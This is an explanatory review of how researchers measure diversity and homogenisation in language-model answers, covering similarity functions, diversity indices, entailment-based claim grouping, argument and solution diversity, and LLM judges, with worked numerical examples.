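In practice, models have a lot in common. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models from ten families 15 invented descriptions of psychotherapy patients. Each model had to interpret the case, choosing from ten schools of therapy, a task picked because therapists can reasonably disagree about it. The researchers repeated the task 30 times per case. The 16 models' interpretations had an average Vendi score of 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of one model,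 so using sixteen models instead of one raised the score by only about 18 percent.

The small difference between the scores is more informative than how low they are, because all the answers to a case shared a language, a patient and an outline. Answers from a group of human therapists following the same instructions would be a better baseline.

The models differed in consistent ways. The model explained 47 percent of the variation in how far an interpretation lay from the others, while the case explained 20 percent. But which model stood out most depended on which others were in the panel, so a user cannot rely on any one chatbot for a dissenting opinion.

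*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people, using answers from about three people for each request. Across several languages, 245 of 253 pairs of models gave answers more alike than those of different people. The eight exceptions all involved two very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English, so their apparent variety came from errors. The average similarity was 65.7 out of 100 between people and at least 71.7 between any two model families. In a large pool, those averages would correspond to 1.52 effective answers for people and at most 1.39 for models. These results agree with Wenger and Kenett, who also found that instructing models to be more creative made their answers only slightly more different.

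Mixing models produces more variety when the model is chosen to suit each question. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares several ways of dividing a fixed number of answers among models and scores the variety of the answers as a percentage. On requests from WildChat, the best single model scored 23.8 percent, and splitting the answers between the best two models raised this only to 25.6 percent. On a hand-picked set of questions, splitting the answers this way lowered the score from 47.0 to 45.6 percent. Using the most varied model for each question raised the scores to 33.0 and 59.6 percent, but this required knowing in advance which model that was. Picking a model at random for each question scored 18.1 and 37.5 percent, worse than always using the best single model. Someone who switches between chatbots without knowing their strengths is closer to the random case.

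Models might differ more if developers trained them on different material. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then repeatedly retrained the models on their pooled output. A single model was best at predicting real Wikipedia text at first, but over ten rounds of retraining, a group of four did best on average. The experiment measured accuracy, not the variety of answers people would receive. Hodel and West also counted four models as a diversity of four, which assumes that the models are completely different from one another. Commercial chatbots learn from heavily overlapping text, so four of them would probably have a diversity much lower than four.

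## Similarity of wording and general meaning

A similarity-weighted diversity score depends on its similarity function, the rule for rating how alike two answers are. Virologists can count mismatched letters between genetic sequences, but researchers have no agreed equivalent for text. Estève and colleagues found about 80 diversity measures, under more than 100 names, in the 188 papers they examined, and the papers rarely justified their choice of measure. The usual similarity functions for text compare wording, grammar or embeddings, and they can give very different results for the same answers.

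### Shared word sequences

Two of the most common functions, BLEU and ROUGE-L, come from research that compared a program's translations or summaries with human ones. BLEU measures how many of one text's runs of one to four consecutive words also occur in the other. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has *l* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the similarity is usually

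$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2l}{m+n}$$

Both functions detect copied phrases well, and anyone can check a result by hand, but they miss paraphrases. "The film bored me" and "I found the movie dull" have only "the" in common, so their ROUGE-L similarity is 2/9, or 0.22. Both functions also give too little weight to small words that reverse the meaning. All eight words of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" appear in the same order in "Claude Shannon is not the father of information theory", so the ROUGE-L similarity is 16/17, or 0.94.

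Comparing every pair becomes slow for large collections. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib and colleagues, 2024) estimates that measures of this kind would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 short texts, which form 1.25 billion pairs. The computing time is negligible for 50 answers to one question, which form only 1,225 pairs, so it matters mainly for conversation logs.

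### Compression

A faster way to detect repetition is to compress the texts. Programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier occurrences. Shaib and colleagues join all the texts into one file and divide its original size by its compressed size, so a higher ratio means more repetition.

Like word overlap, compression misses paraphrases. Gzip also detects repeats only within 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of English, so the order of the texts affects the result. The compression ratio describes a whole collection, whereas the Leinster-Cobbold index and the Vendi score need a similarity for each pair of texts. A researcher can get one by compressing two texts together and measuring how much space this saves compared with compressing them separately.

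Shaib and colleagues compared nine measures on summaries of 500 news articles by six language models, and on human-written text. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most measures based on repeated words and phrases, so reporting several of them adds little. They recommend reporting the ratio with two measures that correlated less with it: a count of four-word sequences that recur in other texts (moderate correlation) and Self-BLEU, the BLEU similarity among all the texts (weak correlation). The case for Self-BLEU seems weak, because it was almost zero for seven of the nine sources of text.

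### The effect of length

Long texts repeat more words than short ones, so they tend to look less diverse. In Shaib and colleagues' data, full news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, compared with 2.37 for their first three sentences. When the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest one about the same article, both ratios were 2.27.

Cutting the texts to equal length also changed the order of the models. StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, had looked more repetitive than Llama-2 before the cut, with a ratio of 2.72 against 2.54. Afterward, its ratio was 2.39 and Llama-2's was 2.96. Likewise, if a chatbot's new release writes longer answers, its text could seem less varied when only the length has changed.

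Cutting texts short is a crude remedy because it discards the end of each answer, including any stock closing line, and researchers have to recalculate every score if they later add a source with shorter texts. Comparing texts that already have similar lengths is better. Shaib and colleagues did this with three groups of essays, each averaging 370 to 375 words. The ratios were 2.90 for essays people wrote alone, 2.94 for essays written with the model GPT-3 and 3.06 for essays written with its successor InstructGPT, so length is unlikely to explain the higher repetition with InstructGPT.

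### Grammatical patterns

Two texts can follow the same template without sharing any words. "The old dog slept" and "A tall man waved" both consist of an article, an adjective, a noun and a verb. A researcher can use software to label each word with its part of speech, then compress the labels instead of the words. Shaib and colleagues found more differences between human and model summaries with this measure than with any other they compared. It does not measure content, since two answers with identical grammar can recommend opposite policies.

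Part-of-speech labels are easy to produce but make only broad distinctions. The English Resource Grammar, which linguists have built by hand over decades, distinguishes about 300 ways of combining words and phrases, called constructions. It also sorts words into about 1,400 lexical types by their grammatical behaviour. For example, "law" belongs to one type as an ordinary noun and to another when a clause completes it, as in "There is a law that shops must close on Sundays."

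Analysing text in this detail takes a lot of computation. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) report in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* that each *New York Times* sentence took an average of about 12 seconds of processor time and 2.4 gigabytes of memory to analyse. The grammar handles about 94 percent of sentences in news text, and no other language has a grammar with comparable coverage.

### Two measures of the same news text

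Constructions and lexical types can give opposite answers about which texts are more varied. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, analysed the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles from October 2023 to January 2024. They also analysed paragraphs by six models released before October 2023, which had continued the same articles from the headline and the first three words. Taking the exponentials of their Shannon entropies gives these effective numbers:

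| | Journalists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Constructions | 28.3 | 25.1 to 26.7 |
| Lexical types | 113 | 110 to 131 |

All six models used a narrower range of constructions than the journalists, but five of the six used a wider range of lexical types. Zamaraeva and colleagues do not explain the result for lexical types. The journalists did, however, use more distinct dictionary entries than any of the models. In samples of 25,000 sentences, each model lacked 5,300 to 6,200 of the entries that the journalists used, and used only 2,000 to 2,700 that the journalists did not.

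Gude and colleagues repeated the analysis with articles from 2025 and six newer models, including GPT-4o. The journalists' writing had hardly changed, but the newer models were less varied than the older ones on both measures, especially in lexical types. The older models had already used a narrower range of constructions than the journalists, and that gap had grown. Most of the older models had been more varied than the journalists in lexical types, but the newer models were less varied.

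It is unclear how much of the fall came from the models being newer, because the older ones were base models that continued a text, while the newer ones had been trained to follow instructions and were asked to write as a professional journalist. Average sentence length rose from 18–19 tokens to 26–30, and the share of sentences with 15 tokens or fewer fell from more than a third to 4 percent or less. Some of the change was in punctuation, which was much less varied in the newer models' text. GPT-4o, for example, wrote few quotations and semicolons.

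### What embeddings catch and miss

Embeddings can detect paraphrases that the other functions miss. The researcher runs each text through an embedding model once and then calculates cosine similarities, which is quick even for many pairs. The similarities mostly reflect the general subject, so two texts that make different claims about the same subject can still score as similar.

Wright and colleagues demonstrated this by using MiniLM, a small, widely used embedding model, to compare versions of the sentence about Claude Shannon. The sentence and its denial had a cosine similarity of 0.94, the same as their ROUGE-L similarity. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" produces a different, false claim, but the cosine similarity was still 0.805. If half of a chatbot's users received a claim and the other half received its denial, a score based on these embeddings would show almost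 complete agreement.

This weakness can hide a trend. When Wright and colleagues sorted the claims in models' answers by meaning, they found that variety had generally increased over time, but the average cosine similarity of the same answers had changed little for most models.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared similarity functions with human judgements. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers to the same question for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings per pair. The correlation with the meaning ratings was 0.42 for the cosine similarity of whole answers and 0.53 to 0.54 for ROUGE-L and BLEU, which measure word overlap. Word overlap may have done better because the answers in every pair already shared a topic, so the ratings depended on the details. Ninety pairs are too few to settle which function best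 matches the meaning ratings, particularly since the researchers had edited some answers to vary their form.

Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. Comparing matched sentences instead of whole answers can also reverse a trend. Between models released in 2024 and those released in 2026, the average distance from one model's answers to another's fell by 10.0 percent when measured on whole answers but rose by 9.6 percent when measured on matched sentences.

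Embedding models also have a maximum input length, which is a problem for long answers. MiniLM uses only the first 256 tokens of a text, so two stories with similar openings could seem nearly identical even if their plots later diverged.

The choice of embedding model also matters. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, assembled collections of Wikipedia sentences that differed in known ways, such as the number of topics. Mean pairwise distance ranked the collections by number of topics poorly with MiniLM but reasonably well with a Qwen model.

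### Meaning or style

*Focus On Facts* (2026) points out that embeddings mix meaning with style. A fall in the diversity score could therefore mean that chatbots now write in the same style, while their ideas are as varied as before.

In *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, Ghods, Liu and colleagues argue that style can heavily bias the spread of embeddings. They wrote the paper for a class at Princeton University. It is undated, but they consulted some of its sources in May 2025. They describe the paper as deliberately provocative and consider it stronger evidence of flaws in the measures than of anything about homogenisation.

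They first compared stories that people and models had written from short prompts. The human stories were more varied in style, and their embeddings were more spread out. They then gave the models the first half of other human stories to complete. The models' text no longer lacked stylistic variety, and the difference in embeddings disappeared. The embeddings may have been measuring style, or a hundred different openings may have led the models to a hundred different plots. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because style and content changed together.

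Ghods and colleagues tried to remove style by having GPT-4o summarise each story as a list of key points before calculating the embeddings. The researchers applied this test only to the completed stories, where the human and model versions were equally varied both before and after summarising. The test would have been more informative on the stories written from short prompts.

A comparison in *emb-diversity* (2026), a paper by Su and colleagues about a software tool, suggests that style has a smaller effect. It used about 800 essays by people and 800 by language models on the same topics. With embeddings designed to capture style, the Vendi score was 3.3 for the human essays and 1.57 for the models' essays. With general-purpose embeddings, the scores were 89.0 and 83.8. The models' style was far more uniform, yet their general-purpose score was only 6 percent lower. Style might matter more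 for answers to a single question, where differences in topic do not dominate the score.

The effect also depends on which aspect of style is considered. In Qiu and colleagues' data, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.54 with similarity of grammar, but only 0.14 with whether both answers used lists. It hardly correlated at all with similarity of length. People's ratings of form depended most on lists. If chatbots all began to answer in bullet points, users would notice, but a score based on embeddings might barely change.

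### The baseline problem

Answers to the same question usually share a topic, a language and a format, so they have a high baseline similarity even if their ideas have nothing in common. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people 100 different ideas, and the similarity function rates every pair at 0.5. Each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other 99, so its ordinariness is

$$\frac{1 + 99 \times 0.5}{100} = 0.505$$

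The Leinster-Cobbold index is 1/0.505, or 1.98, at every order. For *n* answers with a similarity of *b* between every pair, it is

$$D = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,b} < \frac{1}{b}$$

With a baseline of 0.5, the index therefore can't exceed 2, however many new ideas the chatbot produces. For Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors about time, answers with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, which would limit the index to about 1.43. A chatbot that gave everyone the same text would score 1, so total uniformity and total variety would differ by only about 0.43.

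The Vendi score does not have this ceiling, because the small differences between answers add up. At *q* = 1, it is 19.4 for the 100 answers and would be 63 for 1,000 such answers. If the 100 answers were instead all rewordings of one idea, and the function still rated every pair at 0.5, the scores would be the same, although most people would count only one idea. No formula can distinguish the two cases, because their similarity tables are identical.

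Shaib and colleagues' results show the baseline. One of their measures, BERTScore, compares texts by the embeddings of their individual words. Its average was between 0.67 and 0.70 for every source, human or machine, although the texts were about 500 different news articles. Converted to effective numbers, these averages would give every source a score between 1.4 and 1.5. The baseline also varies between embedding models. Ghods and colleagues found notably higher similarities with two larger models than with MiniLM, so a value of 0.8 can indicate different degrees of similarity depending on the model.

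### Rescaling, thresholds and exponential kernels

Researchers can adjust for the baseline before calculating a score. Rescaling sets the baseline *b* to zero and stretches the remaining range:

$$k' = \frac{k - b}{1 - b}$$

Any negative results become zero. A threshold instead counts a pair as the same if its similarity is above some value and as completely different otherwise. An exponential kernel replaces each similarity $k$ with $e^{-u(1-k)}$, where the researcher picks the scale $u$.

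Suppose 50 people get a river as a metaphor for time and 50 get a thief, each in different words. Two answers with the same metaphor have a similarity of 0.85, and two with different metaphors have a similarity of 0.70:

| Conversion | Leinster-Cobbold (any q) | Vendi (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 3.85 |
| Rescaling, baseline 0.15 | 1.36 | 4.66 |
| Rescaling, baseline 0.70 | 3.92 | 26.9 |
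| Threshold 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential, u = 1 | 1.25 | 3.48 |
| Exponential, u = 10 | 6.93 | 66.7 |

The scores for the same answers range from 1 to 100. Most people would count two ideas, and only the threshold of 0.8 gives that result, because it happens to fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Real similarities don't separate so neatly, and a sizeable minority of Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8.

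Rescaling requires choosing a baseline, which is the similarity of texts treated as sharing nothing of interest. Answers to unrelated questions typically have a similarity of 0.15, while answers that give different ideas in response to the same question typically have a similarity of 0.70. The higher baseline is better for counting ideas, but it magnifies small differences in wording, so the Leinster-Cobbold index overestimates the number of ideas at 3.92.

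Qiu and colleagues use random pairs of answers from across their questions and models as the baseline, and pairs from the same model answering the same question as the upper reference. With *D* as the average distance, their normalised similarity between models is

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

An *N* of 1 means that different models' answers are as close as one model's repeated answers. *N* was 0.91 for embeddings and 0.34 for BLEU, which suggests that models say similar things in different words. But this gap may exaggerate the contrast. Random pairs usually concern different topics, so a function that mainly measures topic will tend to give a high *N*. Qiu and colleagues treat *N* only as a relative ranking and report the original distances beside it.

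The conversion can determine whether diversity seems to rise or fall. Suppose every pair among 100 answers from an old release has a similarity of 0.75. Answers from the new release form two groups of 50, with similarities of 0.9 within a group and 0.5 between groups. Without conversion, the Leinster-Cobbold index rises from 1.33 to 1.43. With an exponential kernel at *u* = 10, it falls from 11.0 to 5.2, and with a threshold of 0.8, it falls from 100 to 2.

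Researchers should therefore choose the function and the conversion before they see the results. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) specifies its set of measures in advance, including ordinary embeddings, style embeddings and ROUGE-L. If all the measures move in the same direction, the conclusion depends less on any single choice.

### When the Vendi score breaks down

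Some similarity functions and conversions are unsuitable for the Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng define it only for tables that are positive semidefinite. This means that, for any positive or negative weights $w_i$ that one assigns to the texts,

$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \ge 0$$

A table that fails this condition has at least one negative eigenvalue. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the formula for *q* = 1 does not work.

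Cosine similarity always meets the condition because, if the arrows all have length 1, the sum equals the squared length of the arrow $\sum_i w_i a_i$, which cannot be negative. The exponential kernel preserves this property, but thresholds and rescaling can break it.

If the embeddings of three answers point at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the middle answer has a similarity of 0.87 to each of the other two, which have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. The Vendi score at *q* = 1 is 1.57. Applying a threshold of 0.8 changes the similarities to 1, 1 and 0, and the eigenvalues to 0.80, 0.33 and −0.14. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.5 also produces a negative eigenvalue, though a smaller one.

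After the threshold, the table has a negative eigenvalue, and there is no neutral way to correct it. Replacing it with zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1 gives a score of 1.83, while ignoring the minus sign and rescaling gives 2.42. At *q* = 2, squaring the eigenvalues removes the sign, so software could return a score without warning.

BLEU, ROUGE-L and human ratings also may not produce a positive semidefinite table. BLEU can give a different value when the two texts are swapped, so a researcher first has to average the two directions. Anyone using these functions with the Vendi score should check the smallest eigenvalue.

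## Similarity of opinions, claims and solutions

To compare the content of answers, a researcher has to choose a unit, such as a factual claim, an argument or a way of solving a problem, and then decide when two units count as the same.

### Grouping claims by entailment

Wright and colleagues did this for factual claims. They gave 27 models 200 requests about each of 155 topics, with and without search results. The language model Llama 3.1 70B then split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million short claims, three sentences at a time. The researchers tried three prompts for this step and chose the one that produced the most faithful claims, although it missed about 0.25 claims per passage, compared with 0.06 for the simplest prompt.

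The next step relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" entails "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but not the reverse. Wright and colleagues treat two claims as the same only if each entails the other, which they check with a small model trained to recognise entailment.

Testing every pair of a topic's roughly 450,000 claims in both directions would take about 200 billion tests. The program therefore takes the claims one at a time and tests each against only the six most similar earlier claims, which it finds using embeddings. A claim joins the group of its best match, or starts a new group if it has none. In a trial that tested the ten nearest claims, 98.4 percent of matches were among the first six, though the trial could not detect matches beyond the tenth. A separate program then splits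 up any group of more than 100 claims. The researchers count the claims in each group, bring the samples to equal coverage and calculate the Hill-Shannon diversity.

A language model checked the groups by rating 15,000 samples of three to five claims for cohesion. A rating of 5 meant that all the claims shared at least one piece of information, and 3 meant that about half did. The entailment groups averaged 4.17, compared with 3.48 for groups based on embeddings alone. But 13.8 percent of the checked claims that the entailment method left ungrouped belonged in a group, compared with 0.4 percent for embeddings. Missed matches like these raise the diversity score, while groups that mix different claims lower it.

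The cohesion ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Two people's ratings of the same groups had a correlation of only 0.44 before a third person settled their disagreements. Claims can also share a piece of information without being equivalent, so a group could get a 5 and still break the entailment rule. The researchers did not tune the embedding method's settings, and doing so might have improved its results.

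### Giving credit for partial overlap

The method treats the two statements about the fall of the Wall as completely different because only one of them entails the other. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that many real claims overlap in this way. A graded similarity table would solve the problem. The program could fill it in from the entailment tests it already runs, assigning a similarity of 1 if the claims entail each other, 0.5 if only one entails the other, and 0 if neither does.

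Suppose 40 percent of claims give the year the Wall fell, 40 percent give the exact date and 20 percent say that the Wall surrounded West Berlin. The table is

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two claims each have an ordinariness of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, and the third has 0.2. At *q* = 1, the Leinster-Cobbold index is 2.08. Treating all three claims as completely different would give 2.87, and merging the first two would give 1.65.

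Grading similarity matters most when answers become more detailed. If a chatbot used to give everyone the year and now gives half of them the exact date, strict grouping raises the score from 1 to 2, while the graded table raises it only to 1.33.

The value of 0.5 is arbitrary, so others are worth trying. In the Berlin example, 0.3 gives 2.33 and 0.7 gives 1.88. The table also suits the Leinster-Cobbold index better than the Vendi score, which does not allow negative eigenvalues. A general claim and five more specific versions that do not entail one another are enough to produce one.

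### Position, reasons and emphasis

Two chatbot answers may both support closing a city centre to cars but give different reasons. They may also give the same reasons, with air quality prominent in one and barely mentioned in the other. Positions, reasons and emphasis can each become more alike while the others stay varied, so they need separate scores.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by people and by five models on 195 questions from Room for Debate, a former *New York Times* opinion series. On the 97 questions with two clear sides, the positions were:

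| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Oppose | 43.1% | 34.5% |
| Neither | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| Hill-Shannon diversity | 2.46 | 2.49 |

The models took a strong stance in 63 percent of essays, compared with 76 percent for people, but their positions look as varied as people's. This is partly because the figures pool the questions. If the models had unanimously supported half the proposals and unanimously opposed the rest, the pooled figures would also look balanced, even though anyone asking about a single proposal would have got only one view.

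*MillStone* (2025) compares models' positions issue by issue. On 26 contested issues, or 24 percent of the total, the models' shares of favourable answers differed by less than 10 percentage points. On 21 of these, nearly all answers took the same side, so asking again or switching chatbots would rarely have produced the opposite position. Switching could change the answer on other issues, such as school uniforms, which only Claude Opus 4 strongly opposed.

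Positions are harder to identify in free text than in multiple-choice answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asked models about politicians' social media posts in both formats and found that the results could differ even if a model's underlying position was stable. One reason is that free answers are open to interpretation. But only the multiple-choice format produced refusals, so a change in a provider's refusal policy could look like a change in opinion. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that rephrasing the question changed five models' positions on some issues. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 took identical positions on every issue, so a score based on position would show no change between them, however much their reasons had changed.

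To compare reasons, Kim and colleagues had a Gemini model extract each essay's main argument and supporting arguments. The model then rated pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. If the top two ratings count as a match, 65.3 percent of people's main arguments had no match in an equal-sized sample from their own group, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' main arguments. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar case. Others wrote about religious purification or about how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

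Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. People more often cited a specific case, while models tended to give general principles and hedged recommendations.

The study's design probably widens the gap. The researchers reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative argument, which removes the unusual ones. The newspaper had also invited its contributors, presumably to get some disagreement, so they were likely to be more varied than a random group of people. But when the researchers asked the models for essays that were as varied as possible, the positions became balanced and the range of reasons remained narrower than people's. The share in support fell to 49.6 percent, almost exactly the human figure, while a typical model still covered only 50 to 55 percent of people's distinct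 main arguments.

The share of unique arguments is zero both for ten essays that all make the same argument and for ten essays split evenly among five arguments, so it is not a diversity score. A Hill number would be 1 for the first set and 5 for the second. The four grades of overlap would work well in a similarity table, with values such as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The rules for extracting opinions also affect what a study can find. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, instructs a model to extract judgements, causal claims and recommendations, but not plain facts, practical advice or empty hedges such as "It's complex". This keeps filler out of the score, but if chatbots increasingly avoided taking a view, the score would leave out the hedges they had in common.

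*Narrowing the Horizon* measures emphasis by how often answers mention a topic. The researchers asked models for the best solution to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each. GPT-5 mini extracted keywords from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics using embeddings and manual checks. The sorting was 89 percent accurate when tested. The researchers estimated how training a base model as an assistant changed the odds that an answer would mention each topic, allowing for differences between model families and wordings.

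Renewable energy became more prominent, while nuclear energy, alternative economic systems, and social and political approaches became less so. For poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and reskilling became more prominent, while landlord reform and pension reform became less so. The paper describes renewable energy as about 44.7 times more likely to appear in large trained models than in small base models, but 44.7 is a ratio of odds. If 20 percent of the base model's answers mentioned renewable energy, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 44.7 gives about 11 to 1, or 92 percent of answers, which is 4.6 times the base model's share.

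A diversity score alone would miss some changes in emphasis. If renewable and nuclear energy swapped shares, every Hill number would stay the same, so a study should report the shares too. Counting mentions also gives a passing clause the same weight as a full paragraph. That matters little for the short answers in this study, but for long ones a researcher could use each topic's share of the sentences.

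### Solutions with the same method

Two solutions can give the same result by different methods. To solve 2⁸ = 4ˣ, one can rewrite 4ˣ as 2²ˣ and compare the exponents, or take logarithms of both sides. Both give *x* = 4, but Jain and colleagues count them as different strategies. In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025), GPT-4o wrote programs to sort a list. The working programs all gave the same result, but they used more distinct operations as the temperature rose. Comparing wording can also overstate variety, since renaming every variable in a program changes much of its text without changing its method.

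In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) compared solutions to 1,000 programming contest problems. They labelled each program by its overall approach, technique and data structure (the way a program organises its data). They treated programs as strongly different if their overall approaches differed, and weakly different if only their data structures did. To score whole collections, they trained a small embedding model to imitate the judgements of larger models and calculated the Vendi score. People's solutions scored 14.27, compared with 4.84 for those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most varied of 24 models.

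The human pools typically contained about 25 programs. Fourteen different algorithms among 25 solutions to one problem seems too many, so the score probably includes small differences that the Vendi formula adds together. However, a test based on the labels supports the direction of the result. For problems with two known solutions that took different overall approaches, ten human programs included both approaches 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for ten programs by Google's Gemma 4 31B.

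### Whether a second answer is useful

Outside mathematics and programming, it is often less clear what makes two answers the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for any request. Two answers are functionally different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore functionally equivalent.

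The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a small classifier. On the other 100, it agreed with the human labels 79 percent of the time according to the main text, but 71 percent according to the appendix. The program compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of each existing group and starts a new group if none of them match. The score is the number of groups among ten answers to the same request, which is a Hill number of order 0.

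The 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged between 1.76 groups (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 6.74 (Llama 3.2 1B). The lowest scores are hard to interpret because the classifier makes errors. If it wrongly separated a fifth of equivalent pairs at random, ten equivalent answers would form about two groups on average.

Zhang and colleagues combine variety with quality in a further score, which assumes that a user who has seen an answer asks for another with probability *p*:

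$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\, n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here *k* is the number of answers, $u_i$ is the quality of answer *i* from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. With *p* = 0.8, three different answers of quality 8 have a utility of 8. If the second repeats the first, the utility falls to 5.4. Llama 3.2 1B had the most groups of any model but a utility of 2.81, apparently because much of its variety came from poor answers. Gemma 2 2B had fewer groups but a utility of 4.63.

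The test measures what one user would gain, which is not quite the same as variety across a population. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five examples the paper prints, while the eight researchers named eight different cars. Zhang and colleagues point out that any one person would probably give the same recommendation each time. A user may want that consistency from a chatbot, even though it means millions of users get the same advice.

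Jain and colleagues replace the general test with a definition for each of eight types of task:

| Type of task | What makes two answers different |
|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | A different answer, which signals an error |
| Question with several correct answers | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | A different option |
| Problem with one correct result | A different strategy |
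| Open-ended problem or design | A different solution or strategy |
| Factual explanation | A different perspective on the facts |
| Creative writing | Different tone, genre, theme or structure |
| Advice or opinion | A different viewpoint |

Any method that sorts answers into groups has difficulty with chains of matches, where B matches both A and C but A does not match C. Jain and colleagues put all three in one group. *NoveltyBench* produces one or two groups, depending on the order of the answers and which ones it randomly chooses to compare. The Leinster-Cobbold index avoids the problem because it works directly from the table of matches.

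### Language models as judges

Large language models can apply any of these definitions if the instructions spell them out. Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. When three models were given the definition for the type of task, their judgments had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority vote. The correlation was 0.78 for embeddings, 0.63 for shared vocabulary and 0.60 for the *NoveltyBench* classifier.

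This test was small, with 15 pairs for each type of task, and it omitted mathematics because the annotators could not follow the solutions. It may also have been unusually easy. Two thirds of the pairs came from prompts that used the same definitions to ask for different answers, so the differences were probably the kind the judges were looking for.

Judges are less reliable when they grade the degree of overlap. The judge in Kim and colleagues' study agreed with each of two human annotators on 93 percent of pairs when asked only whether the arguments substantially overlapped. With four grades, agreement fell to 69 and 63 percent. Some of the errors in a graded table matter less, because confusing neighbouring grades changes a similarity by only 1/3, while a wrong yes or no changes it by 1.

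Judges may also use different thresholds for counting two answers as the same. When Jangra and Muresan had six models rate 100 pairs of programs, the models broadly agreed on which pairs were more alike, but not on how alike two programs had to be to count as the same. A researcher who changed judges between two releases could therefore find a trend caused by the change of judge. It is safer to use one judge for all the answers, preferably a downloadable model that no provider can withdraw.

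Cost limits judges to fairly small collections. Wright and colleagues needed about 744 million entailment tests and estimated that running them with GPT-5 would have cost $44,640, at 40 tokens per test. A prompt panel is much cheaper. Fifty answers to each of 100 questions form 122,500 pairs, and at the same price per token, judging pairs of 1,000 tokens would cost about $180 per model, plus the cost of any reasoning the judge writes. For larger collections, researchers can train a small model to imitate the judges, but it is less accurate. Given one pair that the judges had judged alike and one they had judged different, the small model in *DivAlgo* ranked the two correctly about 73 percent of the time.

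A more serious concern is that a judge may have the same blind spots as the chatbots it assesses, because it was trained on similar text. It might treat an unfamiliar argument as a version of a familiar one, or miss differences between two unfamiliar arguments. If people make more of these arguments than chatbots do, the judge would underestimate how much more varied people's answers are.

The evidence that automatic judges of similarity fail to detect when a rare idea is different is indirect. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators of text quality, some of them trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, in 59 to 75 percent of debates, though one of the twelve comparisons was not statistically significant. An evaluator can favour a common argument and still detect that a rare one is different, so the result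 does not show that similarity judges make this mistake. A direct test would compare the judges' similarity ratings with people's, separately for common and rare ideas.

### One similarity function or many

Zhang et al. and Jain et al. disagree about whether one definition of difference can work for every task. Jain et al.'s human ratings give some support to a single definition. Half of the 22 annotators saw only the general instruction to look for meaningful differences, and the other half also saw the definition for the type of task. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so people seem to adjust their standard to the task without being told.

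Automatic measures adjust less well to different tasks. The *NoveltyBench* classifier had a correlation of 0.66 with human judgments for creative writing, but only 0.13 for questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a Harry Potter book." *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes training a second classifier for mathematics because the original did not cover tasks with checkable answers. General measures can still do as well as tailored ones on some tasks. For creative writing, embeddings had a correlation of 0.79 with human judgments, higher than two of the three judges with tailored instructions.

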